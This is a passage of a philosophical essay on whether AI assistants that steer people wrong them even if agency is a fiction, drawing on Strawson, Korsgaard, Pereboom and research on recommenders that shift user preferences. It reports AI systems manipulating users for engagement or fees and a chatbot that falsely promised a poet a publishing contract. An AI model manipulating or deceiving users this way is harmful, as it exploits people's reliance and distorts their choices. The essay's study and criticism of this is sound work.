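A lie is the simplest counterexample to the premise that steering wrongs people only by bypassing their agency. Suppose the assistant had invented a higher salary, and Mara had weighed it carefully against her promise to her brother. The lie would have wronged her without bypassing her agency, since her own faultless reasoning would have produced her decision. A defender of the premise can widen it to say that steering wrongs a person only if it bypasses *or exploits* her agency, but some wrongs have nothing to do with the victim's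 agency.

If the assistant sends people to jobs where they are lonely and overworked, their suffering is real even if their agency is a fiction. Mara was happier abroad, so she can't complain that she suffered, but she can still complain that the company took a risk with her life to earn a fee, much as a pedestrian can complain about a drunk driver who happened to miss her.

Welfare gives less protection against someone who can change what people like. Skinner wanted to design a world that would please its future inhabitants, whether or not it appealed to "people as they now are", according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9*. He had a point, since people often come to enjoy things they once resisted. But if the designers also shape the inhabitants' tastes, the inhabitants' approval is poor evidence that the design was good for them.

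People also have interests that arise from being in someone else's power. Suppose a trustee looks after money that a baby has inherited, and takes a secret commission for putting it into a particular fund. He wrongs her even if the fund does well, but he does not bypass or exploit her agency, because she cannot weigh reasons about investments. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords made a solicitor hand over profits he had gained through his position as adviser to a family trust, although he had acted honestly and the trust had made money too. The judges were guarding against the conflict between an adviser's interests and those of the people who rely on him.

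Mara's case is similar. She relied on the assistant because it knew more than she did about working abroad, and the company used her reliance for its own benefit. The law may or may not treat the company as a trustee, but the comparison shows that a hidden fee can wrong someone who has no agency, so it can also wrong someone whose agency is a fiction.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a more general account of why it is bad to be in someone's power. He argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, and the slave has to hope that he stays in a good mood. Pettit is thinking of people who can make choices, but a dog with an unpredictable owner is also worse off than one whose owner has to answer to somebody.

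### Resentment without a theory of freedom

P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) argues that people do not need a theory of freedom before they may resent how others treat them. Resentment is one of the attitudes he called *reactive*, which *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) defines as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If a man steps on your toe on a crowded bus, you may be angry. Your anger will probably fade if you learn that the bus lurched and threw him against you, because he showed you no ill will.

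We also suspend resentment towards people who cannot take part in ordinary relationships, such as very young children or people with some severe mental illnesses. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them, which MIT OpenCourseWare describes as seeing them as people who need treatment or management. Strawson pointed out that someone who sees another person wholly in this way can talk to her but can at most pretend to reason with her.

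Determinism gives us neither kind of reason to suspend resentment, because it does not imply that everybody acts by accident or is a small child. Strawson claimed that no general thesis like determinism could give us reason to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common interpretations of this claim. On one, people are psychologically unable to give these attitudes up. On the other, nobody can challenge a whole practice using ideas that only make sense within it. McGeer (2014) also finds a consequentialist strand in Strawson's defence of responsibility.

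If Strawson is right, Mara can resent the company without first proving that she has agency. She resents its staff's indifference towards her, which they showed by tuning the assistant to earn fees. They took the objective attitude towards her while their product addressed her as someone to reason with. A person can reasonably resent that pretence without having a view about what reasoning ultimately is.

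However, Strawson's argument works better against determinism than against the denial of agency. Someone who says that nobody acts for reasons is saying that everybody resembles the sleepwalker, and we excuse sleepwalkers. She would also have to say that the company's staff have no will, good or ill, for Mara to resent. Even if people cannot help feeling resentment, that does not show that it is justified. Villagers once resented women they believed had bewitched their cattle, and they had an excellent reason to stop, because the belief was false. Strawson can reply that this was a mistake within the practice, not a reason to give it up, but someone who denies agency altogether thinks the whole practice consists of such mistakes.

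### What steering can destroy

Unlike the thorough denier, a fictionalist can accept that talk of agency is not literally true and still reject the premise that there would be nothing to bypass. What follows is an inference from fictionalism that neither Toon nor Wallace makes.

Suppose that a year before the job offer, Mara asked what could go wrong whenever her assistant recommended something, and changed her mind if the answer was bad enough. The assistant warmly reassured her each time she raised a doubt, and after a year she no longer raised any. Now it recommends the job, and she accepts. She would have accepted even if the contract had let the firm dismiss her without notice, because she no longer looks for such terms.

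Mara's decision would once have varied with the objections to it, but it no longer would. Her friends could discover this change by raising an objection and seeing what she does. A fictionalist would call facts like these props, meaning that they determine what is true in the story about her agency. A person can damage a prop, just as a child can steal one of the bikes that stand for horses in the game.

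Skinner would have to accept the difference too. He ended his book by writing that "no theory changes what it is a theory about", in a passage that Idiolect's *What man can make of man* (2010) reproduces. His discussion of the knife relies on a similar difference. He wrote that taking the knife away prevents an accident but does not prepare the child for a world that contains unsafe knives, whereas teaching him how cuts happen does. That difference remains even for someone who thinks both methods are forms of control.

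The dependence argument therefore requires both that agency is a fiction and that no real difference lies behind the fiction. Very few sceptics believe the second claim. Even sceptics who accept Kim's exclusion argument agree that some people's actions would vary with the considerations put to them and other people's would not.

But not every real difference matters morally. Breaking a thermostat destroys its ability to respond to the temperature but does not wrong it. A fictionalist has to explain why it is worse to destroy Mara's ability to weigh objections. One answer is that this ability protects Mara from loneliness, bad contracts and hidden fees, while a thermostat has no interests to protect. Another is that Mara would object to losing the ability if she saw it happening. These reasons make the ability valuable mostly for what it does for her, but many people think it also deserves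 respect in its own right.

### Korsgaard and the standpoint of someone deciding

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to ground that respect without first proving that people are free. She builds on Kant's claim that we can act only under the idea of freedom. In "Morality as Freedom" (1989), she asks you to imagine waking up knowing that a device in your brain will control everything you do today, by working through your thoughts rather than bypassing them. You still cannot lie in bed and wait to see what the device makes you do, since lying in bed would also be something you did. You have to consider what is worth doing and decide, as if there were no device.

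Korsgaard concludes that freedom belongs to the standpoint of someone deciding, and that scientific discoveries about the causes of behaviour do not compete with it. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she goes from there to morality. Roughly, she argues as follows:

- A person who reflects on her desires cannot act on one until she endorses it as a reason.
- She endorses it in light of some conception of who she is, such as a sister or an engineer.
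- She needs some such conception because she is a reflective being who has to have reasons in order to act, so in treating anything as a reason she values her own humanity.
- Reasons are public, so she must value the humanity of others as well.

When the people who tuned Mara's assistant decided how to tune it, they treated their own ability to reflect as the source of their reasons, but treated Mara's as a mechanism to adjust. If Korsgaard is right, this is inconsistent.

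The last step of Korsgaard's argument is the most disputed. Even if I must see myself as free when I deliberate, it does not obviously follow that I must see you as free. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. If Mara tells a designer to stop, he hears a reason to stop, not just a noise. But a con man understands his victim's reasons and relies on them without treating them as reasons for himself to act, and it is not clear that he contradicts himself by doing so.

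A more modest idea of Korsgaard's applies directly to steering. In a 1986 essay on Kant and lying, she explained why deception is a basic wrong. It works only while its victim does not know what is going on, so she has no chance to agree to it. If Mara would have discounted the assistant's advice on learning about the fee, the company's method depended on her ignorance. If she would have followed the advice anyway, the company would have lost nothing by disclosing the fee. A fictionalist can use this test, because whether a method would still work if disclosed is a question of fact, but she still has to explain why anyone's agreement matters.

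Korsgaard's device also shows a limit of arguing from the standpoint of someone deciding. A person who doesn't know about the device deliberates just as she would without it. From that standpoint, she can tell that she has to make up her mind, but not whether someone else is making the decision for her.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom argues that in one important respect it makes no difference. He imagines a Professor Plum who kills a man called White for personal gain. In every version of the story, earlier causes determine Plum's decision, and Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He endorses the desire he acts on, it is not irresistible, he would have refrained if he had seen strong enough reasons to, and he understands moral reasons even though he often ignores them. The versions differ in how he came to reason as he did. In Pereboom's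 *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), they are roughly these:

- *Case 1*: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill.
- *Case 2*: Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads to the same decision.
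- *Case 3*: Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly, when he was too young to resist.
- *Case 4*: Plum grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world, and often reasons selfishly.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1. Moving the neuroscientists' work back to his infancy seems to make no difference, since he has no control over it in either case. Nor does it seem to matter whether neuroscientists or parents shaped him, if the result was equally beyond his control. But an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world is also beyond his control. Pereboom concludes that Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4 either, and that he is excused in all four cases because factors beyond his control determined his decision.

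Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between two of the cases. They may say that in Case 1 the neuroscientists interfere so directly that the reasoning is no longer Plum's. Pereboom designed the example to avoid this, since Plum often reasons selfishly without their help and the button only strengthens that tendency. Others say Plum is innocent because other people were using him, which does not happen in Case 4. Pereboom replies that our verdict stays the same if a machine that arose by chance does what the neuroscientists did.

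Michael McKenna starts instead from Case 4. Most people do not find it obvious that an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world deserves no blame. If the cases really are alike, this should not be obvious in Case 1 either, and Plum may deserve blame there after all. The argument then ends in a stalemate, because which side seems to win depends on which case one starts from. In another reply, Alfred Mele suggests that the neuroscientists would seem to excuse Plum even if their method had a small chance of failing. If so, it may be the manipulation that excuses him, not determinism.

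Pereboom can still object to manipulation, because his argument makes Plum's manipulated and ordinary decisions alike only in what *Plum* deserves. Someone knocked into a shop window is not to blame for the broken glass, whether a falling branch or a bully did it, but only the bully's victim has a complaint against anybody. Pereboom cannot say that the neuroscientists deserve to suffer, but he can say that they did something terrible to Plum and White, that others should stop them from doing it again, and that they should try to make amends. He defends a form of blame that aims to protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer.

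A sceptic can also point out that manipulators, unlike ordinary causes, want a particular result and can adjust their influence to get it. If Plum had begun to soften towards White, the neuroscientists could have pressed the button again, whereas his upbringing could not have changed in response. Likewise, if users began to turn down jobs abroad, the company could retune its assistant until they accepted. Mara's genes and childhood influenced her decision at least as much as the assistant did, but neither was being adjusted to keep her on course.

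The cases count against the dependence argument in another way. In all of them, Plum weighs reasons and acts on them. If agency is only that, the neuroscientists do not bypass it, yet they still seem to wrong him. Realists therefore also have to explain what is wrong with steering that works *through* a person's reasons.

### Complaints that seem to need realism

Suppose the company earned no fee, and its assistant knew Mara's values better than she did, arranged the considerations so that she would accept, and was right that she would be glad. Suppose also that an independent body inspected the assistant's work and could have stopped it, and that Mara could weigh objections afterwards as well as before. She would have no complaint about her welfare, unaccountable power, or damage to her abilities. Many people would still say the assistant disrespected her, because the decision was hers to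 make.

This complaint seems to need a real self-governing person whose authority the assistant ignored. A fictionalist can say that *in the story* the assistant disrespected Mara, but we don't owe apologies to characters in stories. The fictionalist might do better to compare steering with cheating at chess. People invented the rules of chess, but a cheat really wrongs an opponent who sat down expecting both of them to follow the rules. Similarly, an assistant that invites Mara to think a decision through leads her to expect that it won't settle the matter by other means. The comparison explains why breaking that expectation is wrong, but it doesn't cover a company that never raised the expectation and rearranged what people saw without pretending to reason with them.

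Krook's complaint in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) openly depends on agency being real. He assumes that people have free will and autonomy, and holds that no reward can make up for losing them. He imagines AI systems that act in humanity's best interests and make better decisions than people do, so people gradually hand over their choices and lose the skill of making them. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot look after her own affairs.

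To support this, he recalls the defenders of slavery in the American South who said that slaves were happy. Krook replies that captives cannot be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But if captives are always unhappy, the example shows only that losing one's freedom makes life go badly. To show that autonomy matters apart from welfare, Krook needs an example of someone who has lost it and is truly content. Many people would still pity that person, and a realist can explain that she could have governed her own life but somebody else governed it for her. A fictionalist can say that she has lost abilities. If she never had them, because others ran her life well from the beginning, the fictionalist has much less to say.

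### Rewriting the fiction

People can also revise a fiction. Gerritsen's objection to moral fictionalism was that people who keep a story because it is useful will change it to suit themselves. A fiction that treats people as agents can also be extended to machines. Fisher recommends this in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025) for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He holds that an AI agent is not really a moral agent and nobody can truly hold it to account, but that it is one "according to the fiction", much as a living-room floor is lava according to a children's game.

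Fisher wants to close what he calls responsibility gaps, where something goes wrong and nobody is answerable. The developers of an AI agent write the story about it. They can write that the agent is responsible, which gives people something to hold to account, or that it is not, which makes clear that a designer, deployer or user is. In one of his examples, a psychiatrist relies on an AI agent and a patient receives the wrong drug. If everyone treats the agent as a fictional provider of care from the outset, they are less likely to mistake it for an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the health service take responsibility for what it produces. Fisher insists that the pretence must be open. For instance, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative should make clear to the mourner that she is not talking to that person.

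His proposal works best where it traces responsibility back to human beings. If the agent itself is responsible in the story, the patient still needs somebody to pay for her treatment and change the system, and a fictional character can do neither. A company would have an obvious motive to write the story that way, because it could then tell Mara that the assistant, not the company, had misled her.

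The proposal also relies on a contrast between Fisher's developers, who are real people, and the fictional agent they invent. A fictionalist about human agency gives up that contrast. If Mara too is an agent only according to a fiction, she and her assistant seem to have the same status. The assistant can give reasons for its recommendations, defend them against criticism and apologise for mistakes, so it supplies many of the same props. Another author could write a story in which the assistant has the final say and Mara's doubts are errors for it to correct.

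A fictionalist can resist this by considering whom the story benefits. Mara can be lonely, frightened or pleased, and she will have to live with the result of the decision. If the assistant has no experiences, the result is neither good nor bad for it. This gives us a reason to keep Mara's agency in the story and leave out the assistant's, but the reason rests on her interests, not her agency. It would also fail if an AI system turned out to have experiences.

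### Corporations

Corporations have long had legal rights, even though lawyers call them fictions. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court described a corporation as an artificial being that exists only "in contemplation of law". Corporations can own property, make contracts and sue people who break them, and in the United States they also have some free speech rights. So a thing need not be a real person to have enforceable rights, and a fictionalist might hope to protect human agency in the same way.

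But a corporation's rights seem to serve the people behind the legal fiction. If a thief empties a company's bank account, the loss falls on its shareholders, employees and customers. The Supreme Court gave this explanation in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), when it allowed some family-owned companies to claim religious exemptions. When the law extends rights to corporations, the majority wrote, "the purpose is to protect the rights of these people". Critics also judged the decision by its effect on people, objecting that it protected the owners at the expense of female employees, who stood to lose insurance cover for contraception.

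Some philosophers deny that corporations are fictions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a well-organised company can be a real agent, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. But they also thought that a company's rights should depend on how well those rights serve individual human beings, so on their view real agency alone does not entitle an agent to protection for its own sake.

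The comparison therefore only partly helps the fictionalist. It shows that people can have good reason to give rights to a fiction, but those reasons come from somebody's real interests. When a company no longer serves anybody, its owners can wind it up without having to consider any interests of its own. If Mara's standing as an agent were merely a convenience of this kind, others could withdraw it as soon as it stopped suiting them. To rule that out, a fictionalist has to treat Mara as the person the fiction is there to protect, and so start from what happens to her.

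## What it means for an AI system to optimise a person

What happens to Mara depends partly on what the company trained its assistant to achieve. Engineers usually express this as an *objective*, a number that training pushes as high as possible, such as the fees users bring in or the items they click. If the assistant can raise that number by changing Mara, as well as by finding what she is looking for, training may favour changing her. Optimising a person, in this sense, means choosing what she sees or hears so that her behaviour, beliefs or preferences score higher on an objective.

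### Serving a preference, arguing with it and replacing it

Suppose Mara wants a job within an hour of her father's house. An assistant could serve that preference by finding such jobs. It could also give her reasons to change it, such as telling her that the local firms in her field are about to close. Or it could change her preference to bring in more fees, by showing her pictures of life abroad every morning after a program found that users who see them generate more revenue.

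A single act can fit both of the last two descriptions. Whether the assistant gives Mara reasons depends on how the change works on her, and on whether she would keep her old preference if the reasons turned out to be false. Whether it changes her for the score depends on why it tries to change her. The company might find that accurate information about foreign salaries earns the most fees, and train the assistant to provide it. Mara would then change her mind for good reasons, but she would have received them because they earned the company fees. This seems less troubling than the pictures. But the company would switch to pictures as soon as they earned more, so she could not count on getting reasons next time.

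### Why looking further ahead can make changing someone pay

A system can change people without anyone intending it. Suppose a website shows a user one of two items in each round, using a program designed to maximise clicks. She clicks item A with probability 0.6, however often she has seen it. She clicks item B with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.05, perhaps because she is getting used to it.

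A program that considers only one round shows A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. A program that plans for *n* rounds compares these expected totals:

- Showing A every time: 0.6n
- Showing B every time: 0.4n + 0.05 × n(n − 1)/2

Over nine rounds, showing only A and showing only B tie at 5.4 clicks. Over ten, B wins by 6.25 to 6.0. The first four showings of B lose half a click in total compared with A, the fifth matches A, the next four make up the half click, and the tenth puts B ahead. Mixing the two items never beats the better of these plans, because B gets more clicks than A only if the program shows it often enough to recover the early losses.

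By the tenth showing, the user clicks B with probability 0.85. The program can bring this about without a concept of a preference, using only records in which people who had seen B many times clicked it more. The engineer who made it plan for ten rounds instead of one may simply have wanted it to stop favouring immediate clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied a more complicated case with simulated users. At each step a recommender offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and her preferences moved towards those she could expect the recommender to satisfy. By design, users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement did so and scored 7.49, while one that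 considered only the next choice moved users less far in the same direction and scored 5.71.

To judge these changes, the researchers asked how much users would have valued the same items if they had kept their original preferences. By this standard, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. They also asked how much users would have valued the items if they had developed their preferences while seeing random items, which stood in for having no recommender. The scores were then −1.09 and 2.01. The researchers then trained a long-term recommender to do well on both standards as well as engagement. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but it scored 6.21 on the first standard and 4.57 on the second.

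That result shows that engineers can train a system to avoid such changes, at least in simulation. It doesn't show that the researchers chose the right measures, since they trained the last recommender on the same measures they used to judge it. They also chose a setting where a recommender benefits from changing users, so the study doesn't indicate how often real recommenders do it. They found that a model trained only on what users had seen and picked could estimate the changes well enough to rank the recommenders correctly. A company could in principle run such a check before releasing a system.

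### Which of her preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem more generally. Engineers often model a person's preferences as a single reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues instead use a reward function R_θ that depends on the person's state of mind θ, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same events can therefore score differently depending on which θ one uses to judge them.

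In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores each moment by what Bob thinks at that moment, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by converting him. Before his conversion, Bob would have wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterwards he wants it always to show them.

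Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. Suppose the system would earn more reward on average with her in the second state than it ever could by leaving her in the first. If it scores each moment by her preferences at that moment and plans far enough ahead, all its best strategies involve changing her.

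A system that plans only one step ahead can still influence people harmfully, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, and the system does not account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid clickbait.

The researchers compared eight objectives that a designer might choose, and found a weakness in each:

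| Objective | How it scores what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By her preferences at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final | By her preferences at the end | Almost any influence passes if she ends up approving |
| Initial | By her preferences at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
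| Constrained | In real time, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system can do nothing useful |
| Myopic | By her next response only | Clickbait still pays |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
| Unambiguous | The system may act only if every state of mind she could reach prefers the result to inaction | Often only inaction passes |

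A system scored by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by giving her new ones, but it can still change her as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The last objective has the opposite problem. The states of mind Bob could reach include those that only the system's influence would produce. Suppose the system could show him good science reporting, which he would enjoy. It could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would object to that reporting. The objective therefore forbids showing it to him, even if the system would never have changed him in that way.

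### When she approves of the change afterwards

Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is happy with the outcome.

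Carroll and colleagues describe scoring by a person's final preferences as "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores their earlier ones. Bob also approves of the change in him once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Later approval therefore cannot show that a change was acceptable, and the same is true in Skinner's designed world.

Earlier disapproval doesn't show that a change was wrong, either. Someone using a therapy chatbot may at first endorse the habits of thought that make him unhappy and later be grateful to have lost them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's numbers fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. The numbers record who approves of what and when, but not how the change came about.

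The fault lies in the process. Suppose the user in the click example ends up loving B and is glad she found it. The program would have treated her the same way if B had made her anxious, as long as she kept clicking. The process didn't depend on whether the change was good for her, and she never had a chance to refuse it, so her approval was partly luck. This hardly matters if B is a style of music, but it matters much more if the program is changing whether Mara wants to live near her father.

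A change is easier to defend if it passes Korsgaard's test of disclosure and the person can still reverse it when she finds reason to. Alice's assistant seems to fail Korsgaard's test, because she had asked it in advance to resist the very wish it later encouraged. The therapy chatbot might pass, since people often agree to therapy knowing that it may change their views.

### Losing options to a truthful assistant

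An AI system might tell people only the truth and do what they intend, yet still reduce their control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024), in *Position*, argue that this can happen because such a system succeeds if people judge that its actions fit their intentions, which those actions help to shape. Their longer paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, adds that simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy, so training may favour systems that simplify what people want. People might not object, because they can feel in control when they are not.

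The researchers define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. This differs from the capacity to act for reasons, which someone may use when she takes the only job open to her and may not use when she picks from a hundred offers.

One test of this idea simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each pays one point on average. A program that only observed her choices and rewards still ranked the third action highest 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%, because rare large rewards made its estimates fluctuate.

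They then ran a version where random events changed how much each action was worth to her. Over 10,000 rounds, she kept choosing all four actions about equally often. Next they added an assistant that recommended whichever action it thought she valued most, and assumed that each recommendation increased that action's value to her. The increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but she came to choose one action almost exclusively, though her total reward also went up.

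Small nudges can have this effect because they add up, while random changes mostly cancel out. If a value moved up or down by one unit at random in each round, it would typically end up about 100 units from its starting point after 10,000 rounds. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit in the same direction every round would shift it by a further 50 units in that direction. In the simulation, each nudge also made the favoured action more likely to receive the next nudge.

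The researchers built this feedback into the simulation by assuming that recommendations permanently raise values. The simulated person also cannot get bored, ask a friend or distrust the assistant. The simulation shows that a truthful assistant could narrow someone's choices if recommendations work like this, but not that they do. Measuring the simulated person's reward would not reveal the problem, because it rose as her options disappeared.

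This is the reason for evaluating agency separately from reward. In the researchers' formula, a person's agency is the sum of the values of the goals open to her, taking into account how well she can achieve them. A sum alone would let a big improvement in one goal make up for losing all the others, so when a goal gets worse, they multiply its value by a penalty factor. But the formula as written applies that factor to the value that remains. If the factor is −100 and a goal worth 10 falls to 4, it contributes −400. If the goal disappears completely, it contributes 0, so there is no penalty. A penalty based on how much value the goal had lost would be closer to what they want.

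They also think AI systems will increasingly have to do these evaluations, because people cannot foresee all the effects of a complicated action. This brings back the difficulty with privileged preferences, since the system would need a standard for deciding which of Mara's goals are worthwhile. A system built to protect her agency might then overrule her if she disagreed with it about her own future.

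### Too many choices, or someone else's

Protecting every option may not help someone who already has more options than she can handle. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma that arises as life becomes more complicated. People who refuse help from AI systems may be unable to act effectively, which he calls losing agency. If they accept the help, the systems may frame their choices so thoroughly that their priorities no longer come from themselves. He calls this losing autonomy and describes it as "autocomplete for life".

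Koralus compares such systems to *nudges*, which influence what people choose without removing any option, such as enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudging, argues that nudges are unavoidable because every choice is framed somehow. Koralus replies that nobody has to design a frame, just as many old cities grew without a planner. He also doubts that framing matters as often as people think. Experienced traders are less prone to one well-known framing effect, and some researchers who corrected for journals' preference for positive results found no remaining evidence that nudges work.

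That evidence also makes Koralus's own warning less alarming. If nudges barely work, a system that nudges people constantly may not affect them much either. For his warning to hold, AI systems must nudge people more effectively than pension forms do, perhaps by adapting to each person and influencing many of her choices in a row.

His proposed solution is to build AI systems that ask questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering people towards an answer. Skinner would have pointed out that Socrates' questions led the slave boy to a conclusion Socrates already had in mind. An assistant that asks Mara "Would you regret staying?" but never "Would you regret leaving?" is steering her too. Questions protect her judgement only if her answers can take the conversation in a direction the designer did not plan.

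*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest in decisions that change who a person is and are hard to undo. It borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Someone *opts* for a new life if she faces it as her own decision, aware of the life she is giving up. She *converts* if something overrides her agency and gives her new values. She *drifts* if she ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. The "illusion of opting" arises when an AI system makes it look as though she has opted while weakening her ability to do so.

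Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised his work for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, which never took place. Later he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and travelled to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

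The guard was wronged, but we can explain the wrong by the false statements he was told, without a new concept. Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, then finds that AI has also reduced the number of junior jobs. Nobody lied to him, but students have always had to guess which skills employers would want, so it is less clear that AI weakened his ability to choose.

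The idea is more useful for a case like Mara's. Suppose the assistant tells her there is an 85% chance that she will be satisfied abroad. The prediction may be accurate, but it is about the person she will be after the move, who may value different things. Giving her a percentage can make an open question about who to become look like an ordinary estimate. Ji therefore wants AI systems to acknowledge the limits of prediction, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and help repair the situation when the path they recommended fails and others have closed. Ji also wants them to build people's *meta-capacity*, the ability to form, test and revise their goals with support from others. Someone could have hundreds of options and still lack this ability, so counting options would not detect its loss.

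### Losing influence together

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system manipulating them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers can strike, shoppers can go elsewhere, and a state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour.

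If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, a firm that insists on human workers may lose out to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, which would make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In a milder version, people would still live comfortably, but most economic activity would no longer be for them.

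Every step could be a sensible choice by someone. Mara's employer may replace her team because its rivals have done the same, and she may buy from the automated firm because it is cheaper. The harm comes from the combined effect of these choices, so an assistant that served each person's preferences perfectly would not prevent it.

The argument depends heavily on whether people can keep influence that does not come from their work, such as by voting, owning shares and making laws. Norway has remained a democracy despite a large income from oil, which suggests that a state with another source of money need not neglect its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a decline in one kind of influence to weaken the others, so showing that any one kind could survive alone is not enough.

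### AI as an extension of human agency

An AI system can also help people do what they already want. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that it can become part of human action instead of acting on people from outside. On his view, AI systems learn from language and other data that carry human purposes, and people then use the patterns these systems find to pursue their own purposes. He thinks AI is more than a tool, because people contribute to how it works in a way that they do not contribute to a pair of glasses, but he also rejects the view that AI systems are like human beings.

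If Mara cannot read the language her contract is written in, an assistant that translates it lets her notice a clause she dislikes and refuse to sign. Without the assistant, she would be less able to act on her reasons. Any proposal to protect agency by keeping AI out of people's decisions has to account for this loss, which is one side of Koralus's dilemma.

But the same system can extend one person's agency at another's expense. The program that shows item B serves the company's purpose, and the user's clicks are the means. Noller recognises something like this when he says that online "filter bubbles" manipulate users, mainly for economic reasons. His account explains how an AI system can be part of an action, but it leaves open whose purposes determine what the system does when the company's and the user's conflict. Where people and AI systems adapt to each other, the answer may change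 over time. Mara may have started using the assistant for her own purposes and since acquired others that suit the company.

### Which of these arguments need agency to be real

The argument about society depends least on people having agency. A strike stops a factory whether or not the strikers act for reasons, and Skinner could have recognised the loss of that power as easily as a realist could. The formal work on changing preferences requires only that a being's evaluations can change, so it would also apply to a dog trained to prefer cheap food. But distinguishing between giving Mara reasons and wearing her down requires assuming that her preferences sometimes respond to reasons. Fictionalists and followers of Dennett can accept this as a fact about how she behaves.

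*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* rejects the idea that intentions arise outside the physical world, and attributes them to biology, upbringing and society. Its argument depends on people's choices affecting which goals they reach, but not on those choices being free of earlier causes. The paper is less careful when it suggests that a system that predicted people's choices with more than 30% accuracy might pre-empt their agency, since random guessing between two options is 50% accurate on average.

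Koralus relies on a contrast between priorities that originate in ourselves and priorities that come from elsewhere. Sapolsky would say that all priorities ultimately come from elsewhere. Koralus could reply that a priority is Mara's own if she would give it up when she found good reason to, even if it has a long history of causes. An AI system could still take away her ability to give up priorities for good reasons.

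Ji's argument about the *illusion* of opting requires that people sometimes really opt. If no one ever faces a new life as her own decision, AI systems are not replacing anything real with a counterfeit. A fictionalist could try to describe opting by what people do, such as asking what they would be giving up, disputing the terms or turning back. That would separate Mara from someone who drifts, but it may leave out what Ji cares about most, that the life Mara enters belongs to her.

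Noller's account requires people to have purposes that an AI system can extend. Purposes that are patterns of the kind Dennett described would be enough. Someone who thinks that purposes cause nothing would see Mara and her assistant as two mechanisms that affect each other, but could still find out which one had changed to suit the other.

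## What studies find when people decide with AI systems

In a simulation by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, a person lost most of her options because they assumed that each recommendation changed what she valued. Experiments on real people can test whether advice from AI systems has such effects. But a change of mind is weak evidence by itself. If Mara decides to go abroad after talking to her assistant, the assistant may have told her something she needed to know. Researchers would have to find out how it changed her mind to show that it manipulated her, and find that she weighs reasons less well than before to show that she lost a capacity.

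Researchers could learn more by studying how she decides later without the assistant, how she responds to similar advice from a person, and whether a good objection still changes her mind.

### Following wrong answers

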